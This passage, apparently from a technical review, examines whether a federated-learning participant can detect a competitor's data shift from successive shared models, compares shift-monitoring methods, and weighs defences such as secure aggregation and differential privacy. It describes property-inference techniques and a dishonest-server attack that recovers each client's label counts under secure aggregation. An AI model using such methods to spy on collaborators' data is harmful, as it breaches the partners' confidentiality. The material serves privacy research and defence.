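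A well-trained model can make the noise worse because a few difficult examples supply most of its gradient. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on 99% of 6,700 images and 0.5 on the other 1%. The 67 difficult images then account for about five sixths of the total error that drives training. The next chunk would contain different difficult images, which might change the gradient's direction even if the class mix stayed the same.

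*Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2020) describes a way to separate such noise from a lasting change by keeping a fitted model fixed and computing the gradient for each new labelled example. If the model has the correct form, the average gradient is zero as long as the relation between input and label stays the same, and a small change in that relation generally makes it nonzero. The same relation can change without increasing the model's error rate.

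To reduce noise, they keep a running average of the gradients $s_t$:

$$z_t=\lambda s_t+(1-\lambda)z_{t-1}.$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running average $z_t$ is unusually far from its normal value, relative to the gradients' usual variation. The threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate is set using an earlier stable period. With $\lambda=0.1$, the running average has less than a quarter of the noise of a single gradient, but after a sudden change it takes ten steps to move about two thirds of the way to its new value.

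An observer in federated learning could average updates in the same way, though it would have to account for the ongoing changes in its model. It would also have to use only a small fraction of the network's parameters, because a few dozen rounds aren't enough to estimate how millions of entries in an update normally vary together. The biases of the output layer would be a practical choice.

### Gradients and loss compared on the same task

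De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) compare gradients with loss directly in *Forecasting the Past*, a paper on predicting the paths of road vehicles. They wanted to recognise unfamiliar traffic scenes while a car is driving, when the true future path isn't yet available. They therefore trained an extra network to predict the second half of the observed path from the first half, then scored each scene by the length of the last-layer gradient of this prediction's loss.

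On a dataset whose test scenes included new cities, rain and snow, the gradient score from the last layer had an AUC of 0.71. The loss from the same prediction had an AUC of 0.51, hardly better than guessing. The gradient score over all parameters had an AUC of only 0.59, so most of the advantage over the loss came from choosing the last layer.

Their method judges single inputs with a fixed model, and it uses the gradient's length instead of its direction. Detecting a change in a partner's dataset is a different task, and in one respect an easier one, because the observer can combine evidence from many examples. If scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.71 would correspond to a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores were averaged over 100 independent scenes, the gap would be nearly 8 standard deviations of that average.

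The direction of the effect also varied. In a second dataset, from which De Vita and colleagues had removed certain manoeuvres before training, unfamiliar scenes often produced shorter gradients than familiar ones. They suspect this happened because training had not converged properly. An observer that only looked for unusually long updates could miss such a shift.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

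If the parties care only about the quality of the joint model, they may not need to respond to a shift that leaves the loss unchanged. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as harmful only if it raises a model's average loss above its normal level by more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the shift to 80:20 would be harmless for a model with a confidence of 0.999 and harmful for one with a confidence of 0.8.

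Hospitals have good reason to ignore harmless data shifts, since staff who get too many alarms may stop taking them seriously. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. The data changed over the following years, but the model's performance hardly fell.

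Their monitoring method, D3M, rarely raised an alarm, as intended. It creates variants of the model that fit the original data about equally well, and raises an alarm if the variants disagree with the model on new patients more than usual. When the researchers trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with increasing shares of patients from other age groups, performance fell sharply and D3M raised the alarm.

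A later comparison shows how often more general detectors respond to harmless changes. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. An MMD-based detector caught at least 91% of the changed batches in six of the seven harmful cases, but it raised an alarm on every batch in five of the seven harmless cases. In one of those five, based on US income records, the model had become 9.4 percentage points more accurate.

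Their own detector, CALD, was more selective. On four of the harmless datasets, the better of its two versions raised an alarm at most 8% of the time, but on two others it raised one on more than 90% of batches. They attribute these false alarms to a basic limitation of monitors that compare inputs or representations. The harm depends only on how many new inputs fall where the model makes mistakes, but these monitors also react to shifts elsewhere.

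A competitor looking for any change in production would count these false alarms as successes. A partner that monitors data quality would probably do better to start with the loss and use gradients to investigate once the loss changes.

That partner may have reason to act even when the loss is flat. The observer's validation data represent only its own business, so the joint model could be getting worse for someone else. Zhang, Bui and Apley also point out that the relation between input and label can change without changing the error rate, even though an updated model would make fewer errors. Such concept drift may be hard to detect when it affects few labels. For example, a factory that tightens its tolerances slightly might relabel only 1% of its runs. Brunner and Montuoro assume that concept drift is easy to detect because no joint model can then fit everyone, which is plausible when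 labels conflict widely.

A more sensitive score also reacts to events unrelated to the data distribution. A partner that changes its learning rate or trains for an extra pass can change its update considerably without affecting the loss. The partners could prevent some of these false alarms by announcing changes to their training settings. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated risk decisions, criticises recent methods for detecting harmful shifts because none includes a procedure for responding to an alarm. A contract between partners would need to set out that procedure in advance, including how large a change in the loss they will tolerate and who may inspect the data behind it.

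## How detectability differs between image and tabular data

A factory's sensor logs are tables of readings, whereas the single-model test used images of handwritten digits. Brunner and Montuoro also ran experiments with several clients on both kinds of data. The image datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The tabular dataset was Adult Census Income ("Census"), where each row describes a person and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Shifts looked quite different on Census than on the image datasets, but nearly everything else about the Census experiment was different too, so we can't conclude that tables leak information differently from images.

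### Two clients, one of which shifts

In the first study, an observer and one other client trained together with FedAvg, each going through its data twice per round. At a set round, the other client swapped its data for a set of the same size with a different ratio of even-numbered to odd-numbered classes. (Census has only two classes, so there the ratio is that of one class to the other.) Brunner and Montuoro repeated this with increasingly large shifts, three runs for each, and measured how far their nine scores and the validation loss departed from trend.

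| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per client | 6,700 | 6,700 | 3,900 |
| Rounds | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Round of the shift | 11 | 21 | 51 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Network | Convolutional, 1.2 million parameters | Same as MNIST | Fully connected, 3,600 parameters |
| Best signal | Updates, CMD | Updates, cosine similarity | Representations, CMD |
| Validation loss after a subtle shift | Flat | Flat | Some reaction |
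| Does the signal grow with the shift? | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes, linearly |

On both image datasets, only severe shifts noticeably affected the validation loss, but even rather subtle ones moved the best score away from its trend. The size of that movement did not reliably indicate the size of the shift, and subtle shifts sometimes produced higher scores than severe ones. On the tabular Census data, the best score moved away from its trend in proportion to the shift. Subtle shifts also affected the validation loss somewhat, though less than they affected the best score.

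An observer of the image models could therefore learn at most that something had changed. On Census, it might also estimate the size of the change, but only if it knew how steeply the score rises with the shift. It could perhaps measure this by splitting its own data between two simulated clients and shifting one client's data by known amounts.

The irregular results on images may partly be noise. Each score is the absolute value of the departure from the trend, so chance variation makes it positive even if nothing has shifted, and averaging three scores doesn't remove this effect.

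### Up to ten clients

The second study tested whether the observer could still detect a shift with more clients. On the image datasets, the share of even classes rose to 70%. On Census the shift was to 60:40, "relative to the original ratio". Brunner and Montuoro don't give the resulting shares, and the phrase has several possible meanings. About three quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less. If 60:40 means that the odds of this larger class rise by half, as they do when an even split becomes 60:40, its share goes from 75% to about 82%. If it means that the class grows by a fifth, its share reaches 90%. In log-odds, the first shift is about half the size of the shift on images and the second is larger than the shift on images, so we can't tell whether Census or the image datasets had the milder test.

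| Clients | Clients that shift | Examples per client, images | Examples per client, Census | Shifted share of the global average | Shifted share after the observer subtracts its own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6,700 | 3,900 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 4,400 | 2,600 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 2,600 | 1,500 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 3 | 1,300 | 800 | 30% | 33% |

Brunner and Montuoro report that the shift was clearly visible even in the most challenging setting, while the validation loss showed no sign of it. They conclude that detection works reasonably well for the number of clients expected among industrial partners, but would not extend to thousands.

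Three clients shifted at once in the ten-client run, so it does not test whether an observer can notice one shifting client among ten. The five-client run was harder in that the shift was more diluted. After the observer subtracts its own model, one shifted client out of nine would contribute 11% of what remains, a third of the shifted clients' share in the ten-client run. On images, the other clients' pooled data would go from 50% to only 52% even classes, compared with 57% in the ten-client run. Three firms might shift together if they share a supplier, but a competitor launching a new product would probably shift alone.

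Each client's dataset also shrank as the number of clients rose, because the experiment divided roughly the same total among them. In a real partnership, a new member brings its own data, so the other members' datasets stay the same size. With the same batch size, each client took about a fifth as many training steps per round in the ten-client run as in the two-client run, so the joint model had trained much less by the time of the shift. That could have made the shift easier to see, since class proportions affect a network more strongly early in training.

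On Census alone, the representations changed for a number of rounds before they settled, and the shift then disturbed them again. Brunner and Montuoro argue that an observer can tell the two disturbances apart because the early one is gradual and the shift causes an abrupt spike. This is reasonable if the data changes suddenly after the model has settled, but a gradual shift would look more like further settling, and a shift in the early rounds might be hidden entirely.

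The Census loss is also hard to interpret because it reacted to subtle shifts in the two-client study but showed no sign of the shift in the study with up to ten clients. The first result comes from calculating the departure from trend and the second from looking at a curve, so a small reaction could easily appear in one and not the other.

### What else could explain the difference

The best signal differed between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even though both contain small greyscale images and the experiments used the same network and the same amount of data for both. Whether the data are images or tables therefore can't be the only thing that determines which signal works best.

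The way the shift divides the classes may matter more. Fashion-MNIST numbers its classes from 0 to 9, and the even numbers include T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts, which networks often confuse. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots all have odd numbers. Raising the share of even classes makes all four kinds of top more common, so a shirt is still as likely as before relative to a coat. The network's predictions on difficult images should therefore change little, which would keep the validation loss flat. But the shifted client would train on more of these images, which could easily change the direction of its updates. Census has only two classes, so any label shift changes the balance between the two classes that the network confuses. If this explanation is right, the loss changed on Census because of the number of classes and how separable they are, and a suitable shift on images would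 also change the loss.

Network size could also explain the difference. The image network has about 180 parameters for each of a client's images, while the Census network has fewer than one per record. The image network could therefore memorise its training data much more easily, so swapping in new images would probably disturb it whatever their class proportions, and this could hide the effect of a change in those proportions. The disturbance should be smaller on Census, making the effect of the class proportions easier to see.

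Network size may also explain why representations did best on Census. If the score treats all activations as one list, the last two layers supply 8% of the activations in the Census network (10 of 122 per record) but only 0.2% in the image network (138 of almost 59,000). A change in class proportions acts most directly on the last layers, so its effect would make up a far larger share of the Census score.

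The choice of score also affects the shape of the curve. The first term of CMD grows in proportion to a difference in means, whereas cosine similarity changes roughly with the square of a small shift. The linear relationship on Census might therefore be partly due to CMD as well as to the data. CMD can't be the whole explanation, because it was also applied to updates on MNIST, and the order of the shifts was still unreliable there.

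The clients also trained for different lengths of time before the shift, going through their data 20 times on MNIST, 40 times on Fashion-MNIST and 100 times on Census. *Federated Learning Clients Clustering with Adaptation to Data Drifts* (2024) found that grouping clients by their gradients works poorly in early rounds, before the global model has converged. The same could be true of comparing gradients over time, but shrinking gradients can also make late shifts harder to detect, so it isn't clear which dataset the difference in training time favoured.

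Research on finished models gives little support to a general rule that the makeup of training data is easier to infer for tables than for images, or the reverse. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) tried to tell whether a group such as women made up 50% or 20% of a model's training data. They trained local models on both mixes and checked which models' output probabilities were closer to the target's. On two tabular datasets, of census records and hospital patients, the attack was right 78% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy varied more on images. It was 57% to 90% on photos of faces and 99.9% on X-rays of hands.

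The better signal also varied within a single dataset of faces. For a model that detects smiles, the output comparison recognised the share of women 90% of the time, against 58% for a rival attack that examined the model's parameters. For a model that detects open mouths, where the property was wavy hair, the output comparison reached only 57% and the rival 92%. An earlier paper, *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), found much more leakage from the X-rays than from census records or faces, but gave no good explanation.

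### Choosing the signal afterwards

Brunner and Montuoro chose each best signal in the first table from nine scores after seeing the results, which makes the method look better than it is. If nothing had shifted and the nine scores fluctuated independently, the largest of the nine departures would typically be about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for a score chosen in advance. The real scores are correlated, so the advantage is smaller than this but still present.

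A real observer has to make the same choice without knowing which signal works best. Even on MNIST, the two studies differ. CMD on updates was the best signal in the first, but in the second Brunner and Montuoro plot the cosine similarity of updates and don't say how CMD did with more clients. An observer that used the first study's best signal for one dataset would have had no reason to expect it to work on the next.

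It could choose a signal by simulation, as it might to calibrate the size of a shift. It would split its own data among simulated clients, change the class proportions of one, and see which of the nine scores responds most reliably. But the simulated clients would have less data than the real ones, and both studies suggest that such details matter.

### How to separate the causes

An experiment could start by making the images as similar to Census as possible in everything except their content. It would use two classes, with three quarters of the examples in one of them, and 3,900 examples per client. The network would have a few thousand parameters and no convolutional layers, and the shift would come at round 51 of 100. Flipping some of the labels would lower the network's accuracy to its Census level. If the signal grew linearly with the shift, and the shift also changed the loss, the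 tabular format would not be needed to explain the results.

The next step would be to change one property back at a time, for example by restoring the large network or the ten classes. Suri and colleagues used hospital records with 20 possible surgical procedures as the label, and a tabular dataset like this would show whether the number of classes matters when the inputs aren't images. On Fashion-MNIST, one could compare a shift from coats to shirts with a shift from coats to sandals. If separability matters, the validation loss should change more when coats are replaced with shirts.

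Every condition would need control runs in which the client swaps its data for new examples with the same class proportions. The researchers would also have to choose the signal and the alarm threshold using separate runs. With 60 controls and no false alarms, they could be fairly confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. Sixty controls and 60 shifts in each of ten conditions would make 1,200 runs, which is manageable with networks this small. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) trained 1,024 target models for each of its experiments on finished models. It also made synthetic data for each experiment to study one source of leakage at a time. Synthetic data would be the cleanest way to vary class separation alone.

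Changing one property at a time can miss combined effects. For instance, a large network might memorise its training data only if it also trains for many rounds. The researchers would have to test at least some combinations.

### Other evidence from tables

The closest tabular evidence outside federated learning comes from comparing two versions of one model. Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, trained a network on 50,000 US census records to predict high incomes. They then changed 2,740 of the 27,403 "married" people (5.5% of the training data) to "divorced" and trained the network again from scratch. The attacker knew the original records and that some had changed. It ran those records through both models and flagged the ones for which confidence in the correct income had changed most.

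With two models, the attack flagged 35% of the changed records, but also 26% of the unchanged ones. With only the new model, it flagged 11% and 8%. In both cases about 13% of the flagged records had really changed, compared with 10% for records picked at random. The second model therefore let the attacker flag more records with hardly any gain in precision. Hui and colleagues themselves describe the attack's ability as limited.

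Their attacker had a harder task than Brunner and Montuoro's observer because it had to identify the people whose records had changed. But it had the advantage of already knowing that a shift had occurred, so the results don't measure how often it would have noticed one. Both training runs used the same random seed, and the attacks worked less well in related tests with different seeds. Hui and colleagues suggest running the attack on two models that differ only in their seed, which would serve the same purpose as swapping data without a shift.

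Another of their tests gave mixed evidence on whether a change is easier to recognise when many records share it. The attacker tried to infer the new home state of borrowers whose records had changed in a dataset of loans. It was right 6% of the time when one borrower moved from California to New York, and 48% of the time when 100 did. For moves from Louisiana to Texas, its success rate fell from 27% with ten changed records to 20% with 100. The figures for 100 records come from only ten repetitions each, so neither pattern is very reliable.

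*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduces the main tabular benchmark for shifts that occur in practice. TableShift contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as finance and health care, each with a real difference between the training population and the new one. When a strong standard model predicted whether pupils at different schools would answer the next question correctly, its accuracy fell by 34 percentage points. For predicting incomes in a different part of the United States, accuracy fell by about one point.

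Gardner and colleagues found that, across tasks and models, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in class frequencies, but no clear relationship with changes in the inputs or in the relation between input and label. This fits only loosely with how the Census loss reacted to label shift, because they measured a fixed model on new data, while the observer measures a changing model on fixed data. They also included only tasks in which accuracy fell significantly, so the benchmark can't show how often a tabular shift leaves accuracy unchanged, which is the case a spying competitor cares about.

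TableShift could still make the federated experiments more realistic. Gardner and colleagues point out that real shifts almost always mix changes in class frequencies, in inputs, and in how inputs relate to classes. A target client could start with data from one of the benchmark's training populations and switch to data from its new population partway through.

In *TABMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) showed how to measure the distance between two such populations. They adapted networks trained to make predictions from tables so that each network turns a whole labelled dataset into a single vector. On nine TableShift tasks, they compared the vectors of the old and new populations, using at most 8,192 rows from each. Ranking the tasks by this distance gave almost the same order as ranking them by lost accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.933 and 0.917 for the two versions of the method.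 The best other method reached 0.850.

With nine tasks, swapping two neighbours in a ranking is enough to account for the gap between 0.933 and 0.917, and Kamel and colleagues don't claim that any method is better than another on this test. The vectors also include information about the labels. Class frequencies already track lost accuracy in TableShift, so it would be useful to know how well those frequencies rank the nine tasks without a neural network.

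Tables may still differ from images in how stable the relation between input and label is. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) note in *Explanation Shift* that methods for images often assume a stable relation, because a dog looks like a dog in every dataset. They give the change in people's buying behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of how this assumption can fail for tables.

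Mougan and colleagues detect shifts from changes in the model's explanations, which measure how much each column contributed to each prediction. In one test, two columns each kept the same distribution, but the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. Checking each column separately did not reveal the shift, but the explanations changed clearly. An observer could instead keep its own probe set fixed and compute explanations for it with each new global model. Because columns have names, a change in the explanations might point to something specific, such as furnace temperature becoming a stronger sign of defects. Nobody appears to have tested this in federated learning.

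These methods need very different access to the data:

| Method | Does it need the new data? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Brunner and Montuoro | No | Successive global models and the observer's own probe set |
| Suri and colleagues | No | The model's outputs, similar data and the two mixes to choose between |
| Hui and colleagues | No | Outputs of both models and the original records with their labels |
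| Mougan and colleagues | Yes, but without labels | The model and earlier data |
| Gardner and colleagues | Yes, with labels | The model and earlier labelled data |
| Kamel and colleagues | Yes, with labels | Earlier labelled data and a pretrained network |

A competitor can't use the last three to spy because they require the data it is trying to learn about, but the data's owner can use them. For example, a factory could measure the distance between its old and new logs and send its partners only the result, as long as they trust it to report the figure honestly.

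## What protects a collaborator from this inference

A factory may want to hide a production change from the company that runs the server or from the other manufacturers. The best-known protections for federated learning hide the factory's update from the server, but they don't protect against a competitor that only studies the shared model. Brunner and Montuoro tested no defence against their own attack. They don't expect encryption to stop an observing client, and they call differential privacy "very relevant". The existing tests used other attacks, so any estimate of how well each defence would work against this one rests mostly on reasoning.

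### Encryption stops the server

Secure aggregation usually works by masking. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026, *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*). In the earlier two-client example, the observer sent 0.50 for one parameter and the target sent 0.34. With a mask of 7.21, the server receives 7.71 and −6.87. It can't recover either original value, but the masks cancel in the sum, so it still gets the correct average of 0.42.

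The observer also receives 0.42. It doubles this, subtracts its own 0.50 and has the target's 0.34, exactly as it would without masking.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Huang and colleagues write that in cross-silo projects, the server sends the encrypted result back and each client decrypts it. The server doesn't see the global model, but every client does, including competitors. They suggest that cross-silo projects may prefer homomorphic encryption to differential privacy. That preference makes sense only if the clients fear the server more than each other.

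Under secure aggregation, the server still sees the global model and could compute Brunner and Montuoro's scores itself. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a 2026 survey, lists a property inference attack that needs only the global model and works under secure aggregation.

A dishonest server can also separate the sum into its parts. In *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the server sends each client a slightly different model. It sets the scale of one batch normalisation layer to zero and the offset to a constant that differs between clients. All of a client's examples then produce the same activations and the same output probabilities in the last layer, and the server knows both in advance.

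The server can then recover each client's gradient by solving a system of linear equations. For a given class, let $g_u$ be client $u$'s bias gradient and $e_u$ its preset activation. The aggregated bias gradient is the sum of the $g_u$, and an aggregated weight gradient is the sum of the $g_u e_u$. Suppose two factories have activations of 1 and 3, and the sums are 0.13 and 0.23. The factories' gradients must then be 0.08 and 0.05. If the preset probability of a defect is 0.1 for both, subtracting the gradients from it gives defect rates of 2% and 5%.

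In tests on five image datasets, this attack recovered every client's label counts with 100% accuracy. It still worked well when clients added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each gradient entry. But it assumes that each client takes one training step on a batch of known size, and that the number of clients is at most one more than the number of inputs to the last layer. Wang and colleagues leave FedAvg, where clients take many steps, to future work.

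Wang and colleagues consider the attack stealthy because it changes only 128 parameters in their larger networks and the gradients look nearly normal. But clients could probably detect it easily. The altered model gives the same prediction for every input, so a quick run on validation data would expose it. Clients could also compare checksums with one another, since they should all receive the same model. Wang and colleagues did not test either check.

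### Hiding the model from the clients

Cryptography could stop a competitor from making this inference only if the partners kept the model itself encrypted. Mazzone and colleagues keep selected layers encrypted throughout training. In one of their tests, encrypting a single layer produced a 17.8-fold reduction in the leakage that reveals whether a given record was in the training data. Training was about four times faster than with the whole network encrypted.

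That result concerns individual records. Encrypting only the last layer might not hide a label shift. It would stop an observer from estimating class proportions from that layer's gradient, but the other layers would remain visible, and in Brunner and Montuoro's single-model experiment they also reacted to the shift, though less strongly.

Clients can also send their encrypted data to several servers that jointly train the model without decrypting it, which Capano and colleagues call outsourced learning. If the clients receive only the finished model, they have no successive versions to compare. However, outsourced learning can be a thousand times slower than ordinary training. Federated learning with encrypted updates is about ten times faster than outsourced learning, but it reveals the intermediate models. Partners that retrain regularly would also create new versions to compare. Salem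 and colleagues showed that even a model that only answers queries leaks some information through its outputs.

### Sending less information

Melis and colleagues tested whether clients could protect themselves by sharing only part of each update. Two parties trained a model on student-written texts, and the observer tried to infer facts about the texts and their authors. When the parties shared only 10% of their updates, the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.84 for the author's region, from 0.93 to 0.90 for the author's gender, and from 0.99 to 0.94 for whether the text was truthful. A tenth of a large update still has many entries, so it isn't surprising that much of the signal survived.

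Melis and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, but it made the attack stronger. The attack's AUC for inferring the author's region rose from 0.94 when each neuron had a 10% chance of being switched off to 0.99 at 70%, while the joint model became slightly worse. The researchers suggest that dropout makes the remaining features more informative and the participants' updates more different from each other.

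### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy adds random noise and gives a mathematical limit on what any observer can learn. Let $M(D)$ be everything an observer receives when the training data are $D$. Training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

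Let $S$ be the set of outcomes in which the observer's detector raises an alarm. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can catch a real change at most 14% of the time. This limit holds for any detector, including future ones.

The protection from differential privacy depends on which datasets count as neighbours. In the usual record-level version, neighbours differ in one record, and the probability of any output can differ between them by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. But if the defect rate in a chunk of 6,700 logs rises from 2% to 5%, 201 records differ, and the bound weakens to $e^{201\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=1$, this is too large to be a useful limit. Keeping the factor below 10 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.01. The noise might still blur the shift in practice, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this. Melis and colleagues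 make the same point about property inference in general.

In the participant-level version, neighbouring datasets differ in all of one client's data, so the guarantee covers a change in defect rate, a new alloy or any other change in that data. The guarantee has to hold over the whole training run, since each round reveals a little more. In the simplest accounting, the $\varepsilon$ values of all the rounds add up, although other methods give a tighter bound.

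### Why a few clients can't afford it

To provide participant-level privacy, each client first clips its update, which means scaling it down if it is longer than a fixed length $C$. Adding or removing one client then changes the sum of the updates by at most $C$. The server adds Gaussian noise to every parameter in the sum. If the standard deviation is also $C$, the noise in a model with $d$ parameters has a total length of about $C\sqrt d$. Dividing by the number of clients $n$ gives the noise in the average:

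$$\text{noise length}\approx\frac{C\sqrt d}{n}.$$

The average of the true updates has length at most $C$. The table gives the length of the noise, in multiples of $C$, for Brunner and Montuoro's two networks and for the output layer of their image network alone.

| Clients | Image network, 1.2 million parameters | Census network, 3,600 parameters | Output layer only, 1,290 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
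| 2 | 548 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 365 | 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 110 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 11 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With three clients, the image network's weights would change almost entirely at random. Comparing successive updates would certainly fail, because their expected cosine similarity would be below 0.00001, while chance alone would make it vary by about 0.001. But the partners would no longer have a usable model.

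Even this much noise doesn't guarantee secrecy, because it is spread over 1.2 million directions. Suppose the shift changes the target's clipped update by $0.5C$ in a direction the observer knows. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only $C$, so the change is half a standard deviation per round. If the change persists, it adds up to about 2.2 standard deviations over 20 rounds, so hiding it reliably would take more noise.

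The calculation also assumes that the clients trust the server to add the noise. If each client adds the full amount to its own update, the noise in the average grows to $C\sqrt{d/n}$, or 632$C$ for the image network with three clients. With secure aggregation, each client can instead add a smaller share, so that only the sum has the full amount. This was the most common approach in the systems that Capano and colleagues reviewed. But an observing client knows its own share and can subtract it. With two clients, this removes half the variance, so each client would still have to add the full amount to be protected from the other.

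Experiments agree with the formula. Melis and colleagues tried to train a gender classifier with participant-level privacy, but the classifier didn't converge with any number of participants they tried, up to 30. They believe the method needs thousands of participants.

Training fewer parameters would reduce the total noise, so a few manufacturers could start from an existing network and train only its output layer. But with three clients, the noise vector added to that layer is still twelve times as long as the longest possible average update.

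More recent work hasn't removed the problem. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) studies organisations that add noise to their own updates before a regional server combines them. Usually, every organisation adds the same amount of noise, enough to protect the most exposed one. The others then add more than they need, which makes the joint model less accurate.

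Rangwala and colleagues show how to distribute the noise more efficiently. An organisation that shares its region with many others is already partly hidden by their noise, so it can add less of its own. This raised accuracy by up to 14.8 percentage points on images and 12.2 on text, compared with equal noise for everyone. The method limits what an outside observer can learn about an organisation's class proportions, which is the kind of secret at stake here. But it brings no improvement when all regions are equally exposed, and four manufacturers that report directly to one server have no regions for it to use.

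Adding only as much noise as the model can tolerate without losing accuracy may not protect a partner. Ma and colleagues add different amounts of noise to their virtual clients so that their attack learns to work on noisy updates. Noise also protects less over time, because the correlation between a client's updates that *IntraShuffler* describes persists from round to round, while the noise is new each time and partly averages out.

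### Protecting one fact instead of everything

A factory may only need to stop competitors from telling whether its defect rate is 2% or 5%, rather than hide its whole dataset. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) offers definitions for this, and distinguishes facts about a particular dataset, such as the defect rate in this month's logs, from facts about the process behind it, such as the factory's long-run defect rate. *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2023) restates the dataset version within Pufferfish, a broader framework in which the data's owner lists the secrets, the pairs of secrets that must stay indistinguishable, and the plausible data distributions.

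Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, use a similar but more general definition. It has the same form as differential privacy, but compares two distributions $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ that could have produced the data:

$$\Pr[M(\text{Data})\in S\mid\theta_i]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\text{Data})\in S\mid\theta_j]+\delta.$$

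The required noise depends on how much the released numbers differ between the two cases. If they differ only in one known direction, the owner can add noise in that direction alone. For a network with over a million parameters, this could take far less noise than adding it in every direction.

Chen and Ohrimenko tested their methods on five statistics from groups of 100 census records, such as average age and the number of women. An attacker guessing whether 45% or 55% of the group earned more than $50,000 was right 75% of the time without protection and close to 50% of the time at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Their methods needed far less noise than extending record-level privacy to the whole group. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the total error was 70 for their best variant and 7,395 for that extension.

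An error of 70 is still very large, since the two counts can't exceed 100 and the averages are smaller, so the protected statistics would have been of little use at the level where the attack failed. Setting $\varepsilon=1$ reduced the error to 13, which is more practical but gives less protection.

Applying this to federated learning would also require the factory to know how its updates depend on its defect rate. It could estimate this by training on resampled logs, but the relationship changes as the model changes. Chen and Ohrimenko acknowledge that such modelling may be difficult in practice. The protection also covers only the secrets on the list, so if the factory hides its defect rate and then introduces a new alloy, the guarantee doesn't cover the alloy. Property classifiers have a similar limitation, since they miss changes they weren't trained to find.

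### Changing what the factory sends

Some measures need no noise or encryption. The ones below follow from how the attacks work, but none has been tested as a defence.

The factory can add new data gradually. If the share of defects in its training data rises from 2% to 5% over ten rounds, each step is 0.3 percentage points, which may produce no spike in Brunner and Montuoro's scores. An observer that estimates class proportions could still notice the rise, so gradual addition hides the date of a change better than the change itself. It also means the joint model learns about the new product later.

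It can also keep the class mix in its training data constant. Out of 6,700 logs with a 5% defect rate, the factory could use all 6,365 sound runs but only 130 of its 335 defective ones, which brings the rate back to 2%. The last layer's gradient would then not reveal the new rate. Afterwards, the factory would correct for the difference by adding 0.95 to the log-odds of a defect in its own copy of the model. But it would have discarded three fifths of its defect examples, which are probably the ones the model needs most. The new product's logs might also look different, and resampling wouldn't hide that.

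Before sending an update, the factory can compute the observer's scores on it, which is a better check than validation loss. The factory has an advantage over any observer because it sees its own update undiluted. It can also train on several ordinary chunks of data to learn how much the scores normally vary. If the new update stands out, the factory can add the new data more slowly.

Holding the update back, an option Brunner and Montuoro mention, is riskier. When the same four firms take part in every round, an absence right after a production change might reveal the change. To hide this, the factory would also have to skip some ordinary rounds. Passing the check doesn't prove that the update is safe, because a competitor may use a score the factory didn't think of.

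Contracts can forbid partners from saving old models or analysing them for information about each other, but nobody can see whether a partner complies, because it does the calculations on its own machines. A service provider could enforce the rule better by running the training inside locked devices that only return predictions. Kuo and colleagues found little research on legal privacy requirements, which the practitioners they interviewed consistently named as a major obstacle.

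| Protection | Does it stop the server? | Does it stop another client? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | From seeing single updates, if it is honest | No | Tests of a dishonest server; arithmetic for clients |
| Homomorphic encryption of updates | Yes | No | How the protocol works |
| Encrypting chosen layers | For those layers | Partly | Tests on inference about single records |
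| Sharing 10% of each update | Partly, at most | Slightly | Tests with two parties |
| Record-level privacy | No guarantee | No guarantee | Definition |
| Participant-level privacy | If clients add the noise | Yes, with enough noise | Proof; training failed with up to 30 participants |
| Distribution privacy | For listed secrets | For listed secrets | Proof; tests on summary statistics |
| Phasing in, resampling, self-checks | Partly | Partly | Reasoning only |

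### Hiding a secret also hides a fault

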